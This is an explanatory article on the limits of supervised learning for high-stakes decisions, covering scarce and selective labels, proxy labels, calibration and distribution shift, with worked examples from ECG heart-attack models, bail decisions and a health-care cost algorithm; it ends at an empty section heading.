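# Limits of supervised learning for high-stakes decisions: scarce labels, sensitivity to changes in the data, and explainability

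## How supervised learning works and what high-stakes use requires

Supervised learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer builds a predictive model from past cases whose correct answers, called labels, are already known. The method dates from the 1950s, and institutions still use it for much of the routine prediction they act on. Hospitals use such models to estimate which patients will deteriorate, develop complications or die, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*. The European Society of Cardiology (2026) reported in March that AI readings of heart tracings beat standard pathways at detecting heart attacks caused by a blocked artery. Outside medicine, *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes how the American company Upstart predicts whether loan applicants will be able to repay,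 and how public agencies score child-welfare referrals, suspected benefit fraud and applications for homeless services. More than 60% of Americans live in places where courts use risk scores in deciding whom to release before trial.

Three limits of supervised learning matter most when a wrong answer can harm someone's health or deprive them of their home or liberty. Labels are scarce or distorted, accuracy can fall when the data change, and a neural network's predictions are hard to explain.

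### Learning from past cases

A model can be trained to predict heart attacks from electrocardiograms (ECGs). When a patient arrives at an emergency department with chest pain, a nurse records an ECG, which measures the heart's electrical activity from twelve angles for ten seconds. At 500 measurements a second per angle, the recording contains 60,000 numbers, which are the model's input, x. The label, y, is 1 if the patient turned out to be having a heart attack and 0 if not. The label arrives later than the ECG and costs much more, because doctors have to establish the diagnosis from scans, the patient's later course and repeated blood tests for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases.

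The model is a function f with adjustable numbers inside it, called parameters, of which a neural network may have millions. It turns a tracing into a probability p = f(x). A loss then measures how bad that probability was, given the label. A common choice is −ln(p) for a patient who did have a heart attack and −ln(1 − p) for one who did not. If the patient had one and the model gave 0.9, the loss is about 0.1; had the model given 0.1, the loss would be 2.3, and at 0.01 it would be 4.6. Confident mistakes cost the most. Over n past patients the average loss is

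(1/n) × [loss(f(x₁), y₁) + loss(f(x₂), y₂) + … + loss(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

and training is the search for parameter values that make this average small. The computer takes a handful of cases, works out which small change to each parameter would lower their loss, makes the change, and repeats the step many thousands of times.

Training can use any pattern in the heart tracings that lowers the average error, whether it comes from heart muscle short of oxygen or from electrical noise in one hospital's machine. A model with enough parameters can even reach a very low average error by memorising its training patients. Developers therefore keep some labelled cases, called the test set, out of training and measure accuracy on those.

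### Measures of accuracy

The most widely reported measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who had a heart attack than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. *External validation of an artificial intelligence–based ECG algorithm for the early diagnosis* (Champetier, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial Korean model, AiTiA MI, on the ECGs of 12,630 emergency patients in two European cohorts and found AUROCs of 0.79 and 0.84. A single troponin test on arrival did better, with AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.93.

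AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) point out in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that dividing every probability by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, although patients in grave danger would then look safe. AUROC therefore doesn't measure calibration, which is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 30 of every 100 patients with a score of 30% should have the disease. AiTiA MI ranked the European patients fairly well, but those with scores above 20% had heart attacks less often than predicted.

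Acting on a probability requires a decision threshold, the score at or above which a patient counts as high-risk. Sensitivity is the share of patients with heart attacks who score at or above the threshold, and specificity is the share of other patients who score below it. Raising the threshold lowers sensitivity and raises specificity. AiTiA MI has two thresholds, one for sending patients down the "no heart attack" path and one for the opposite. In the first European cohort, the lower threshold, 2%, had a sensitivity of 97.6%, short of the 99% its designers had aimed for, and a specificity of only 16.8%. About one patient in seven fell below it, including 23 who were having heart attacks. The upper threshold, 41.8%, had a sensitivity of 50.9% and a specificity of 88.3%.

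About half the patients above that upper threshold were having a heart attack. This proportion depends heavily on how common heart attacks are in the group tested, and in this cohort 19% of patients had one. With the same sensitivity and specificity in a population where 2% did, only about one in twelve patients above the threshold would be having a heart attack.

Choosing the threshold requires a judgement about harms that statistics can't replace. If a patient's probability of disease is p, treatment is worthwhile when p times the benefit of treating a sick person exceeds (1 − p) times the harm of treating a healthy one. Van Calster and colleagues apply this rule to a model that predicts whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. A threshold of 10% means accepting nine unnecessary advanced operations for each necessary one. Clinicians from different countries put the acceptable threshold between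 5% and 40%.

### What a test set can and cannot show

The usual guarantee behind a test score assumes that the training, test and future cases are all independent draws from the same distribution. In the heart example, that means the same mix of patients, machines and medical practice, and the same relation between tracing and diagnosis. If the assumption holds and a model classifies 90% of 1,000 test patients correctly, its accuracy in the whole population is very probably within two percentage points of that figure. With 10,000 patients, the margin shrinks to about 0.6 percentage points. The calculation does not depend on the model's inner workings, so it applies equally to a network with millions of parameters and a five-line checklist.

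The reliability of a test therefore depends on how its cases were obtained. Talwar (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, states that they must be fresh, unavailable to the training process, and drawn from the distribution of interest. He also considers models that may already have trained on their test cases, a growing concern with models built from most of the internet. An evaluator who sees only such a model's outputs on those cases can accurately estimate its performance only if a small number of distinct cases makes up nearly all of the distribution. Questions to a transit agency's chatbot may come close to meeting this condition, but heart tracings presumably do not, because no two are identical.

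Even a flawless test set can't show how well a model works for people outside the pool that supplied it. AiTiA MI had an AUROC of 0.91 in Korea, well above either European figure. Champetier and colleagues found that part of the gap came from the mix of cases. Heart attacks that arise from a shortage of oxygen to the heart rather than a clot made up 5% of the total in the Korean data and about 20% in Europe. The doctors who assigned the labels in the two places may also have interpreted the definition of a heart attack differently. Such drops are common but not inevitable. The Swedish model in *Fully Automated Diagnosis of Acute Myocardial Infarction Using Electrocardiograms* had an AUROC of 0.82 in the centres that supplied its training data and 0.83 at a third centre.

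Even within a single hospital, the pool of labelled patients can differ from the patients a model will be used on. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, trained three models on patients whom doctors had sent for catheterisation, an invasive examination of the heart's arteries, because only those patients had a definite label. Among catheterised patients, the AUROC was between 0.740 and 0.770. For untested patients, the study used serious cardiac events over the next 30 days in place of the missing diagnosis, and the AUROC fell to between 0.381 and 0.478, which is worse than guessing. This substitute is imperfect, and the change of outcome alone would probably have lowered the AUROC somewhat, but it less easily explains why the ranking reversed. Testing only on catheterised patients would not have revealed the reversal.

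### From prediction to decision

A prediction estimates what is true or what will happen, but a good estimate does not settle which action is best. Liu and colleagues formalize this difference between prediction and decision, using X for what an institution knows about a person, D for what it decides and Y for the outcome. A supervised model estimates the risk R(X), the probability of the outcome given X. The most common way to use this estimate is a threshold policy, in which the institution acts whenever R(X) is above a threshold t. Because the action is supposed to change Y, each person has two possible outcomes, Y(1) if the institution acts and Y(0) if it does not. The benefit of acting is the difference between them.

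Ranking people by risk and ranking them by benefit can give opposite orders. Suppose one patient has a 40% chance of dying without an operation and a 38% chance with it, while another has a 15% chance without it and a 5% chance with it. A risk score ranks the first patient higher, but operating on 100 patients like the second would save ten lives on average, compared with two for 100 patients like the first.

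Estimating benefit is much harder, however, because nobody observes the same person's outcome both with and without the intervention. It requires either a randomised trial or the assumption that the records contain everything that influenced earlier decisions. Liu and colleagues also accept that an institution may have good reasons to prioritise the people at greatest risk on the basis of need, as long as it makes that choice openly.

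The record of deployed systems suggests that the distinction matters in practice. Liu and colleagues cite a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which a data-driven advising programme raised graduation by seven percentage points. They also cite an observational study of Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropouts, which found little or no effect. In another trial, caseworkers largely ignored recommendations of job programmes chosen by estimated benefit. For medicine, Van Calster and colleagues conclude that good discrimination and calibration do not by themselves justify using a model to guide decisions. The first question on the checklist in *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, is what decision the tool changes.

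### What makes a decision high-stakes

A decision is high-stakes when a mistake would do serious, hard-to-reverse harm to an identifiable person to whom the decision-maker owes proper consideration. In *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, Cen and Raghavan (2022) take the death penalty as the extreme case. In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), the US Supreme Court struck down mandatory death sentences because a court must weigh the individual offender's character and the circumstances of the offence. Cen and Raghavan extend this reasoning to statistical models. Training minimises average error, and accuracy is also an average, so every model has exceptions, people for whom it is wrong through no fault of their own, and usually nobody can identify them in advance. Cen and Raghavan argue that when the potential harm is great, a decision-maker should presume that the person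 is an exception and inflict the harm only once sufficiently confident that the person is not.

In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, a memorandum from the head of the US government's personnel office, Kupor (2026) quotes the official federal definition of "high-impact" AI. It covers systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect, among other things, civil rights, health and safety, or access to housing, credit and employment. A system stays in this category even if an official signs off on the decision, unless the official's own review of the record supplies the justification.

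Besides overall accuracy, high-stakes use requires evidence about the people whom the decisions affect. In the European test of AiTiA MI, the AUROC was about the same for women and men, yet women made up 36% of the patients and 32 of the 57 people whose heart attacks the model missed at the lower threshold. Champetier and colleagues caution that numbers this small may mislead, but the AUROC alone would not have revealed the possible disparity. A model must also stay accurate over time and from place to place, since institutions often buy models that others built and tested elsewhere. Liu and colleagues give the example of a widely deployed American alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When outside researchers tested it, it missed 67% of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts on 18% of all hospital patients.

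The requirement that a model give reasons somebody can check is more open to dispute. Doctors prescribe drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands if trials show they work, and one could hold models to the same standard. The objection is that trials and test sets give averages, and a person refused bail wants to know whether the average applies to them. Without reasons, neither they nor the judge can tell if the score rests on an error in the file. AiTiA MI gives a probability without indicating which features of the tracing produced it, and Champetier and colleagues expect this to limit its use on its own. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin goes further and argues against using such black boxes for high-stakes decisions at all.

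### Three separate limits

Problems with labels, stability and explanation often occur together, but each can occur without the others. The tools that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care show how labels alone can cause errors. As Liu and colleagues describe, these tools predict a patient's future medical costs, because billing records are plentiful and nobody records need for care. Cost is a proxy label, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters. A sick person who cannot get treatment has low costs and so appears healthy. This error would remain even if the population never changed and the formula were short and easy to understand, and another million billing records would not fix it.

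Google's attempt to track influenza from search queries had a different fault. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the model was accurate at first, but by 2013 it was overestimating the amount of flu by a factor of two, apparently in part because people's search habits had changed, some of them in response to changes in Google's own product. Labels were not scarce, since real counts of flu kept arriving and revealed the error. A clear explanation of the formula would not have prevented the change in search habits either.

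The model in *A deep learning ECG model for identification and localization* is perhaps the closest example of the third limit, explainability, on its own. Its developers used 540,372 emergency tracings paired with the results of catheterisation. Its AUROC for heart attacks with a blocked artery is at least 0.95, and it performs similarly across ages, sexes and makes of ECG machine. But many of these blockages leave no mark on the tracing that a doctor would recognise, so a cardiologist has little means of confirming the model's alarm from the same tracing. More tracings from more hospitals might well improve the accuracy further, but they would not make the alarm easier to confirm.

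## Why labelled examples run short

Hospitals and lenders hold huge numbers of records, but a supervised model can learn only from the labelled ones. Sugiyama and Uchida (2025), in *Learning from Hard Labels with Additional Supervision on Non-Hard-Labeled Classes*, attribute shortages of data to the rarity of the event, the cost of observing it and lack of time. Confidentiality is a fourth cause. Earlier decisions also leave some records unlabelled, as they did for the patients whom doctors never sent for catheterisation.

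### Four causes of scarcity

Expert time is usually the largest expense. *FLARE* (2026), a framework for deciding whether hospitals should adopt an AI tool, breaks down the staff costs of developing a model from 835 cases in Heidelberg. It assumes a radiologist takes 22 minutes to label each case, or about 306 hours in all. Labelling accounts for 16.28 of the 25.22 Canadian dollars spent per case, which is probably too low because the calculation uses a slightly lower hourly wage for a radiologist than for a data scientist. Even when each label is quicker, a large dataset can take hundreds of hours. *S-Chain* (2025) estimates that marking 12,000 brain images takes about 600 hours of doctors' time. Outside medicine, *When Labels Are Scarce* (Khalal, Fettal and colleagues, 2026) reviewed methods for finding security flaws in software and found that reliable labels are expensive and unevenly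 spread across types of flaw.

Rare outcomes stay scarce even in very large collections. *CODE-II* (Abreu, Paixão and colleagues, 2026) describes 2.7 million ECGs from a Brazilian telehealth network, which cardiologists labelled using a set of 66 diagnoses. The team set aside 8,475 further tracings for testing and took care to include rare diagnoses, but only 0.4% of these tracings, about 34, showed the classic pattern of a heart attack with a blocked artery.

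Other outcomes are common but take a long time to observe. A lender can be sure that a borrower has repaid only when the loan ends. Lukas (2026), in *Epistemic Compression*, analysed 1.35 million loans issued through the American company LendingClub between 2011 and 2016, all of which had ended by the last quarter of 2018. A model trained on them at that point would have learned only from people who had borrowed at least about two years earlier.

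Confidentiality limits access to many existing labels. Lukas also used intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. The records carry no names, but researchers must complete training in the protection of human subjects and sign an agreement before they can see them. The Brazilian collection covers 2.09 million patients, but only 15,000 of them (0.7%) are in the part open to everyone.

### A bound on the number of cases

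Learning theory gives one estimate of how many labels are enough. A test set measures a single model that is already fixed. In training, the same cases also select the model from many candidates, and with enough candidates one of them will fit the sample well by luck. A guarantee for training therefore has to cover every candidate at once. For a finite set of candidates H, the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves that this many cases suffice:

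n ≥ ln(2|H|/δ) / (2ε²)

Here n is the number of independent labelled cases and |H| is the number of candidate models. The tolerance ε is the largest acceptable gap between a model's error rate on those cases and its error rate in the whole population, and δ is the acceptable chance that at least one candidate exceeds that gap.

The proof starts with one fixed model. Its prediction on each case is either right or wrong, like the toss of a biased coin, so the chance that its observed error rate differs from the true one by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). With |H| candidate models, the chance that at least one differs by that much is at most |H| times this bound, or 2|H|e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for n gives the formula.

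Suppose a hospital wants a checklist that flags any patient with at least three of the listed findings, chosen from 20 possible findings. Each finding is either on the list or off it, so there are 2²⁰, or about a million, candidate checklists. For at least a 95% chance that every checklist's error rate on the labelled cases is within five percentage points of its true error rate, the hospital needs ln(2 × 1,048,576/0.05) / (2 × 0.05²), or about 3,511 labelled cases. Doubling the number of checklists adds only 139 cases, because the requirement grows with the logarithm of that number. Reducing the gap to two percentage points raises the requirement to about 21,940 cases. The guarantee covers only the gap between the two error rates, so even the best checklist may still have a high error rate.

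For a neural network, the formula can greatly overestimate how many labelled examples are needed. A network with a million parameters, each stored in 32 bits, is one of 2^32,000,000 possible networks, so the same tolerances would require 4.4 billion labelled patients. In practice, networks with far more parameters than training cases often predict well. The bound is loose because it counts every network the parameters could represent, including those that training would almost never reach. *From Approximation to Emergence* also describes an experiment by Zhang and colleagues that shows why no bound based on such a count can work. They assigned random labels to real inputs, and their networks learned the labels almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new cases. Networks of the same kind trained on the true labels predict new cases well, although |H| and n are the same.

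Newer bounds are more informative. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, replaces the number of candidates with the compressed size of the trained network. If a network fits its data and compresses to a small file, it has probably found a real pattern rather than memorised its cases. These bounds are useful even for models with billions of parameters. However, a hospital would have to train the network before measuring its compressed size, so it can't use these bounds to work out in advance how many cases to label.

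### Measured learning curves

Developers therefore tend to measure the need directly. They train a model on a small set of cases, then on larger and larger ones, and plot its accuracy on unseen cases against the number used. This plot, called a learning curve, usually rises steeply and then flattens. A common formula for it is

AUROC(n) = α − β/n^γ

where α is the level at which the curve flattens, β sets how far below that level it starts, and γ sets how quickly the gap closes.

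Silvey and Liu (2024), in *Sample Size Requirements for Popular Classification Algorithms in Tabular Clinical Data*, fitted learning curves to 16 large clinical datasets, half of them generated artificially from smaller real ones. They recorded how many cases each method needed to come within 0.02 of its AUROC on the full dataset. The median was 696 for logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs. It was 3,404 for random forests and 9,960 for XGBoost, two methods that combine many decision trees, and 12,298 for a small neural network. The neural network's requirement varied widely by dataset, from 1,824 to 180,835. Logistic regression also had a lower target to reach, because its AUROC on the full data was on average 0.028 below that of XGBoost.

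Where a learning curve seems to flatten depends on the measure of accuracy. On the Brazilian ECGs, the AUROC averaged over all 66 diagnoses rose steeply up to about 15,000 patients and slowly after that. Training on the full collection instead of 15,000 patients raised the AUROC from 0.951 to 0.978 and the area under the precision–recall curve from 0.410 to 0.561. The second measure depends on precision, the share of alarms that are correct, which is hard to keep high when a diagnosis is rare. Abreu and colleagues attribute the continuing gain to better coverage of rare diagnoses. A developer who tracked only the AUROC might well stop labelling too soon for patients with those conditions.

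Learning curves can also be used to forecast how many labelled examples a model will need. In *How many samples to label for an application given a foundation model?*, Nechaev, Przhezdzetskaia and colleagues (2025) fitted the formula to chest X-ray models trained on at most 50 positive cases and calculated how many positives would bring the AUROC to 0.90. For scarring of the lungs, the forecast was 2,545 with a network pretrained on everyday photographs and only 8 with one pretrained on a million pairs of images and text. For a broken collarbone, it was over a million with either. Nechaev and colleagues conclude that 50 to 100 positives are often enough to predict a model's eventual accuracy, but some of their forecasts appear to be wrong. For collapsed lung tissue, they forecast that the second network would need 67 positives, yet it reached an AUROC of only 0.81 when trained on all the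 available cases. *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (2026), an overview of such methods, describes the accuracy of extrapolation as variable.

A learning curve applies only to cases from the source it was measured on. *QTcNet*, a network that measures an interval between two points in the heartbeat, was trained on ECGs from two collections. Adding tracings from the larger collection beyond an equal mix improved accuracy only on that collection, while the average error on tracings that experts had measured elsewhere began to rise. The final training set therefore used 60,150 tracings from each collection.

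### Labels for testing

Testing needs labels too, and for rare outcomes it can need more than training does. If 1% of patients have a disease, a random sample of 10,000 contains about 100 who have it. Suppose a model catches 90 of them. The 95% interval around a measured sensitivity s, based on m positive cases, is roughly

s ± 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/m)

which here runs from 84% to 96%. At the bottom of that range the model misses four times as many patients as at the top. Narrowing the interval to two percentage points either side takes about 864 positives, or some 86,000 randomly chosen patients. Equally precise figures for women and men separately would take 864 positives of each sex.

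A developer can save effort by seeking out positive cases, but the sample no longer shows how common the disease is, so it cannot by itself show what share of alarms would be correct. Pretraining on unlabelled data may let a model learn a finding from 50 positives, but measuring its sensitivity that precisely still takes the same 864.

Test labels need more careful checking than training labels, because mistakes in them distort the model's score. For *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (2026), 17 specialist radiologists from four countries checked labels that a language model had extracted from written reports. Three of them reviewed each case independently.

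### When experts disagree

Several cardiologists read each of the 8,475 Brazilian test tracings. They agreed completely on 74.4% of them, and a majority vote on each diagnosis settled the other 2,166. Complete agreement is a strict standard when there are 66 possible diagnoses, and agreement on individual diagnoses was high. Median Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was at least 0.90 for 50 of the 66. But a vote can't correct a mistake that most readers share. And as Abreu and colleagues note, an ECG alone cannot confirm some conditions, such as heart attacks, so agreement about a tracing is weaker evidence than a confirmed diagnosis.

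Errors in the labels can make measured accuracy misleading. Suppose 5% of the labels in a yes-or-no test are wrong at random. A perfect model would score 95%, and a model that is actually right 95% of the time would score 90.5%. A model that learned to reproduce the labellers' mistakes could score higher than the perfect one while being worse for patients.

Sometimes a case has no single right answer. Sugiyama and Uchida treat the true label as a probability when annotators disagree or the outcome depends partly on chance. If 70% of cardiologists would call a tracing abnormal, no fixed answer can match a randomly chosen cardiologist more than 70% of the time. Their analysis also suggests that poor labels make additional cases less useful. When training labels are far from the true probabilities, the dominant term in their bound on the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^(1/4) instead of 1/n^(1/2),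 where n is the number of training cases. Halving that term then takes 16 times as many cases instead of four.

### Labels that age

Collecting labels for longer may not provide more usable examples, because the relationships in the older data may no longer hold. Lukas argues that the usable supply is at most the number of new cases per year multiplied by the number of years for which the relationships in them hold. He calls this period the data's half-life and defines it as the time a model takes to lose half its initial advantage over a naive prediction.

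Lukas's example is predicting deaths in intensive care. With 7,000 suitable stays a year and a half-life of about three years, a hospital would have 21,000 usable stays. Lukas sets the minimum at 100 cases for each independent quantity the model must capture. For 12 such quantities, the number of variables in an established severity score, the minimum is 1,200 cases, and he admits that 21,000 is "at face value sufficient". It also exceeds the median requirement that Silvey and Liu found for neural networks. He argues that changing conditions make the true number of quantities much larger than 12, and that data collection must start again with every new clinical guideline, but he doesn't measure either effect.

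The half-lives are also illustrative. Lukas suggests one to three years for consumer credit and possibly less than one for fraud, where criminals adapt to the model. His comparison of simple and complex models suggests that the rate of decay depends on both the model and the data, so no dataset has a single half-life. The argument is more convincing for outcomes that take a long time to appear. If lending patterns hold for three years and a loan takes two years to resolve, most of the label's useful life is over before anyone can train on it. Retraining does not avoid the problem, because it needs fresh labels from the new period.

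### What a few hundred verified cases can support

Models trained on small datasets sometimes perform well. In *Detecting Deceptive Recruitment*, Siraj, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues (2026) trained models to recognise job advertisements that lead to forced labour. Between April 2022 and April 2024, anti-slavery organisations supplied 164 advertisements that their casework had linked to confirmed exploitation, and the researchers added 300 from vetted employers. To protect victims, the organisations shared no identities, testimony or case files. An XGBoost model using measurable features of the text and images, such as readability and sharpness, had an AUROC of 0.992 on 93 held-out advertisements. It flagged all 33 deceptive advertisements and four of the 60 legitimate ones.

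Siraj and colleagues credit the quality of the labels, which record confirmed outcomes rather than someone's opinion of an advertisement. That is plausible, although they did not test it by training on worse labels. Repeated splits of the data gave an AUROC of about 0.98, which supports the claim that the two groups in this collection are easy to tell apart. It is much weaker evidence of how well the model would work on a recruitment platform. Catching all 33 deceptive advertisements is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 89%. If 100 advertisements in a batch of 10,000 were deceptive, the same false-alarm rate would produce about 660 false alarms.

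The choice of legitimate advertisements may also have made the task too easy. Visa sponsorship came up in 48.8% of the deceptive advertisements and 3.7% of the legitimate ones. Siraj and colleagues attribute this gap partly to legitimate employers advertising domestic jobs, so the model may have partly learned to recognise jobs abroad. They acknowledge that honest small employers may also write plainly and use poor images, and that recruiters could use AI to improve their wording. They had too few cases to hold out a later period or a separate region, so they could not test how well the model would perform on either.

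*Robust screening of atrial fibrillation with distribution classification* provides stronger evidence that a small number of labels can be enough. Its method for detecting this irregular heart rhythm levelled off in accuracy at about 50 to 100 positive training examples. In separate tests on three collections of ECGs, models trained on one collection had AUROCs between 0.92 and 0.98 on the other two.

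## Labels that depend on earlier decisions

A court can observe whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if a judge releases them, so cases where the judge refuses bail have no label. Lenders lack labels for applicants they turned down, and employers for candidates they did not hire. Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised this difficulty for machine learning in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Medical statisticians had long studied a version of it called verification bias, for which Schubert and colleagues cite a 1983 paper by Colin Begg and Robert Greenes. Doctors mostly order a definitive test for patients they already suspect of having the disease, so a study of tested patients alone can misjudge how accurate a cheaper test would be for everyone else.

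### Why more labels do not help

Suppose 1,000 defendants have identical court records. Judges, who also see how each one behaves in the courtroom, release 600 of them, and 60 reoffend. Of the 400 they detain, 120 would have reoffended if released. The true rate for people with this record is 18%, but the rate among those released, the only ones with labels, is 10%. Collecting a hundred times as many cases in the same way would make the 10% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 18%. Chen, Li and Mao (2025) state more generally in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* that, as labelled cases accumulate, a model's measured error rate approaches its error rate among the people whom earlier decision-makers selected, which can differ from its error rate in the whole population.

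A developer could in principle correct for courtroom behaviour if the records described it. But even complete records don't help with people whom every judge would detain. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, give the example of New Hampshire, where defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for release. A group that is never released has no labels, so a model can score its members only by extrapolating from other people.

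Developers must also decide what to do with the unlabelled cases, and the two simplest choices can cause opposite errors. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women arrive at a hospital with the same symptoms, and 100 of each have heart disease, so the true risk is 10% for both groups. Doctors test 500 of the men and find 80 cases, but test only 200 of the women and find 50. A developer who records every untested patient as healthy would estimate the risk at 8% for men and 5% for women. One who discards the untested patients would estimate it at 16% for men and 25% for women.

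In *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, Chang and Wiens (2024) find the first practice in many medical models and warn that it could lead a model to recommend even fewer tests for women. The second error resembles what Rambachan and Roth (2020) call bias reversal in *Bias In, Bias Out*. In their basic setting, the more biased a decision-maker is against a group, the more an algorithm trained on the resulting labels favours that group. For example, if an employer hires only the best women, the women in its records look better than the men.

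### How hidden disease can reverse a ranking

In these examples the labels misstate how high the risk is, but Schubert and colleagues show that selective testing can also make a model rank patients' risk in the wrong order. This can happen when a diagnosis covers both disease that is visible in the model's input and disease that isn't. For example, some patients with a dangerously poor blood supply to the heart have a normal ECG, and doctors test them because of symptoms or blood results that the model doesn't receive.

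Let π be the share of patients with a given tracing who have the hidden kind of disease. Let a be the chance that doctors test a patient who has it, and b the chance that they test one who doesn't. Bayes' rule then gives the odds of hidden disease in each group:

odds among tested patients = π/(1 − π) × a/b

odds among untested patients = π/(1 − π) × (1 − a)/(1 − b)

Suppose π is 5%, a is 90% and b is 10%. Of 1,000 patients with the same harmless-looking tracing, 50 have hidden disease. Doctors test 45 of these 50 and 95 of the other 950. So 45 of the 140 tested patients (about 32%) have hidden disease, but only 5 of the 860 untested patients (0.6%) do.

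A worrying tracing changes the calculation because doctors treat it as a reason to test. If they test 90% of patients with such a tracing, whether or not those patients have hidden disease, a equals b and hidden disease stays at 5% in both groups. Suppose also that visible disease affects 2% of patients with the harmless tracing and 25% of those with the worrying one. If no patient has both kinds of disease, and testing does not much alter the share with visible disease, the total risks are roughly as follows.

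| | Harmless-looking tracing | Worrying tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Tested patients | 2% + 32% = 34% | 25% + 5% = 30% |
| Untested patients | 2% + 0.6% = 2.6% | 25% + 5% = 30% |

A model trained on the tested patients would rank the harmless tracing as the riskier of the two, which is correct for tested patients but would be badly wrong for untested ones. The order reverses whenever the gap in hidden disease between the two kinds of tested patient (here 27 percentage points) exceeds the gap in visible disease (here 23).

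Schubert and colleagues simulated the effect using exact probabilities, so a shortage of data could not have caused it. When 70% of cases were hidden disease and doctors' suspicions fully determined who was tested, the AUROC among untested patients was 0.38. Under the same testing policy, it fell below 0.5 once hidden disease reached roughly 35% to 40% of cases. Neither selective testing nor hidden disease caused a reversal on its own.

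### Evidence from two hospitals

Schubert and colleagues looked for the same reversal in real patients, using records from a Boston emergency department. The records cover 2,437 visits that led to catheterisation and 65,854 that led to neither catheterisation nor a stress test. The team took three models pretrained on heart tracings and trained them further to predict which catheterised patients would receive a stent or bypass operation within ten days. For untested patients, they had to judge the models on cardiac events within 30 days instead. All three models' AUROCs fell from at least 0.740 among catheterised patients to below 0.5 among untested ones. The models also tended to rank untested patients who died within 30 days as lower risk than those who survived, with AUROCs of 0.387 to 0.442.

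In a second experiment, the team trained models to predict different targets in catheterised patients in Chongqing, China, and applied them to the untested patients in Boston. Models trained to recognise three kinds of heart attack that can alter the tracing had AUROCs of 0.680 to 0.709. The best of these models was trained to recognise a blocked artery, and 2.7% of patients in the lowest tenth of its scores had a cardiac event, against 30.5% in the highest tenth. The model trained on unstable angina, a shortage of blood to the heart that doesn't kill muscle and can leave the tracing normal, had an AUROC of 0.310, and event rates fell from 34.3% in the lowest tenth of its scores to 5.7% in the highest. A model trained on heart attacks and unstable angina together had an AUROC of 0.517, barely better than guessing.

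The change of outcome makes the first experiment hard to interpret, because the patients who need a stent are not always those who have a cardiac event within a month. For the Chongqing models, Schubert and colleagues also measured 30-day events among the catheterised Boston patients, so we can separate the change of outcome from the change of patients. The unstable angina model had an AUROC of 0.486 for stents and bypasses in that group, 0.402 for events in the same group, and 0.310 for events among the untested. About half of the fall therefore came with the change of outcome, compared with about two-thirds for the combined target. The comparison is imperfect because catheterised patients often receive treatment that affects their later outcomes.

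Schubert and colleagues do not give the same breakdown for the three models trained in Boston, so it is unclear how much of those models' reversal came from selective testing. The comparison between targets is better evidence, because the untested patients and the outcome are the same for every model. It fits the theory well, except that one of the three successful targets was a type of heart attack that can also occur with a normal tracing. In Chongqing, however, the tracing predicted this type much better than it predicted unstable angina (AUROC 0.737 against 0.618), so visibility on the tracing is probably a matter of degree.

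### Labels that stand in for something else

Labels can mislead even when every case has one. The best-known example is the use of medical costs as a proxy label for need. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), by Ziad Obermeyer and three colleagues, compared the health of Black and White patients who had received the same score from a widely used commercial algorithm. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, patients with scores at or above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for a programme of extra care, while those from the 55th to the 96th could join depending on their doctor's view. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had on average 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients.

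This happened because health systems spent less on equally ill Black patients, because these patients had worse access to care. Obermeyer and his colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. A conventional accuracy test would not have revealed the problem because, as *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* notes, the algorithm predicted costs equally well for both groups.

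The study prompted New York State to begin investigating a major health system over its use of the algorithm, according to UChicago News' *New UChicago initiative aims to improve health care algorithms for underrepresented groups*. A University of Chicago centre also set up an initiative to help developers, users and regulators apply the findings. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reported that Obermeyer's team was working with the developer to address the problem.

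Later research looked at how to choose better labels and inputs. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* compared total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions as labels, and found that 1,024 patients, 3% of those available, were enough to identify the least biased label. Developers can only choose among recorded measures, though, and a count of chronic conditions presumably misses any that no doctor has diagnosed. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* argues that when the label is a proxy, adding an input can make predictions of the true outcome worse, contrary to the common view that developers should use every input they have. For example, living far from a clinic might lower a patient's costs without making them any healthier, so a model that used distance would predict costs more accurately but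 be less accurate about need.

The labels available to child-welfare hotlines are both proxies and selective. Call workers decide whether to send a social worker to a child's home, and the models that assist them predict whether the authorities will later place the child in care. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues point out in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) that many children at risk need help that does not involve removing them from their families. An agency that investigated only likely removals would miss these children. The visit may also reduce the danger, in which case the label understates the risk the child faced at the time of the call.

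### Outcomes that treatment alters

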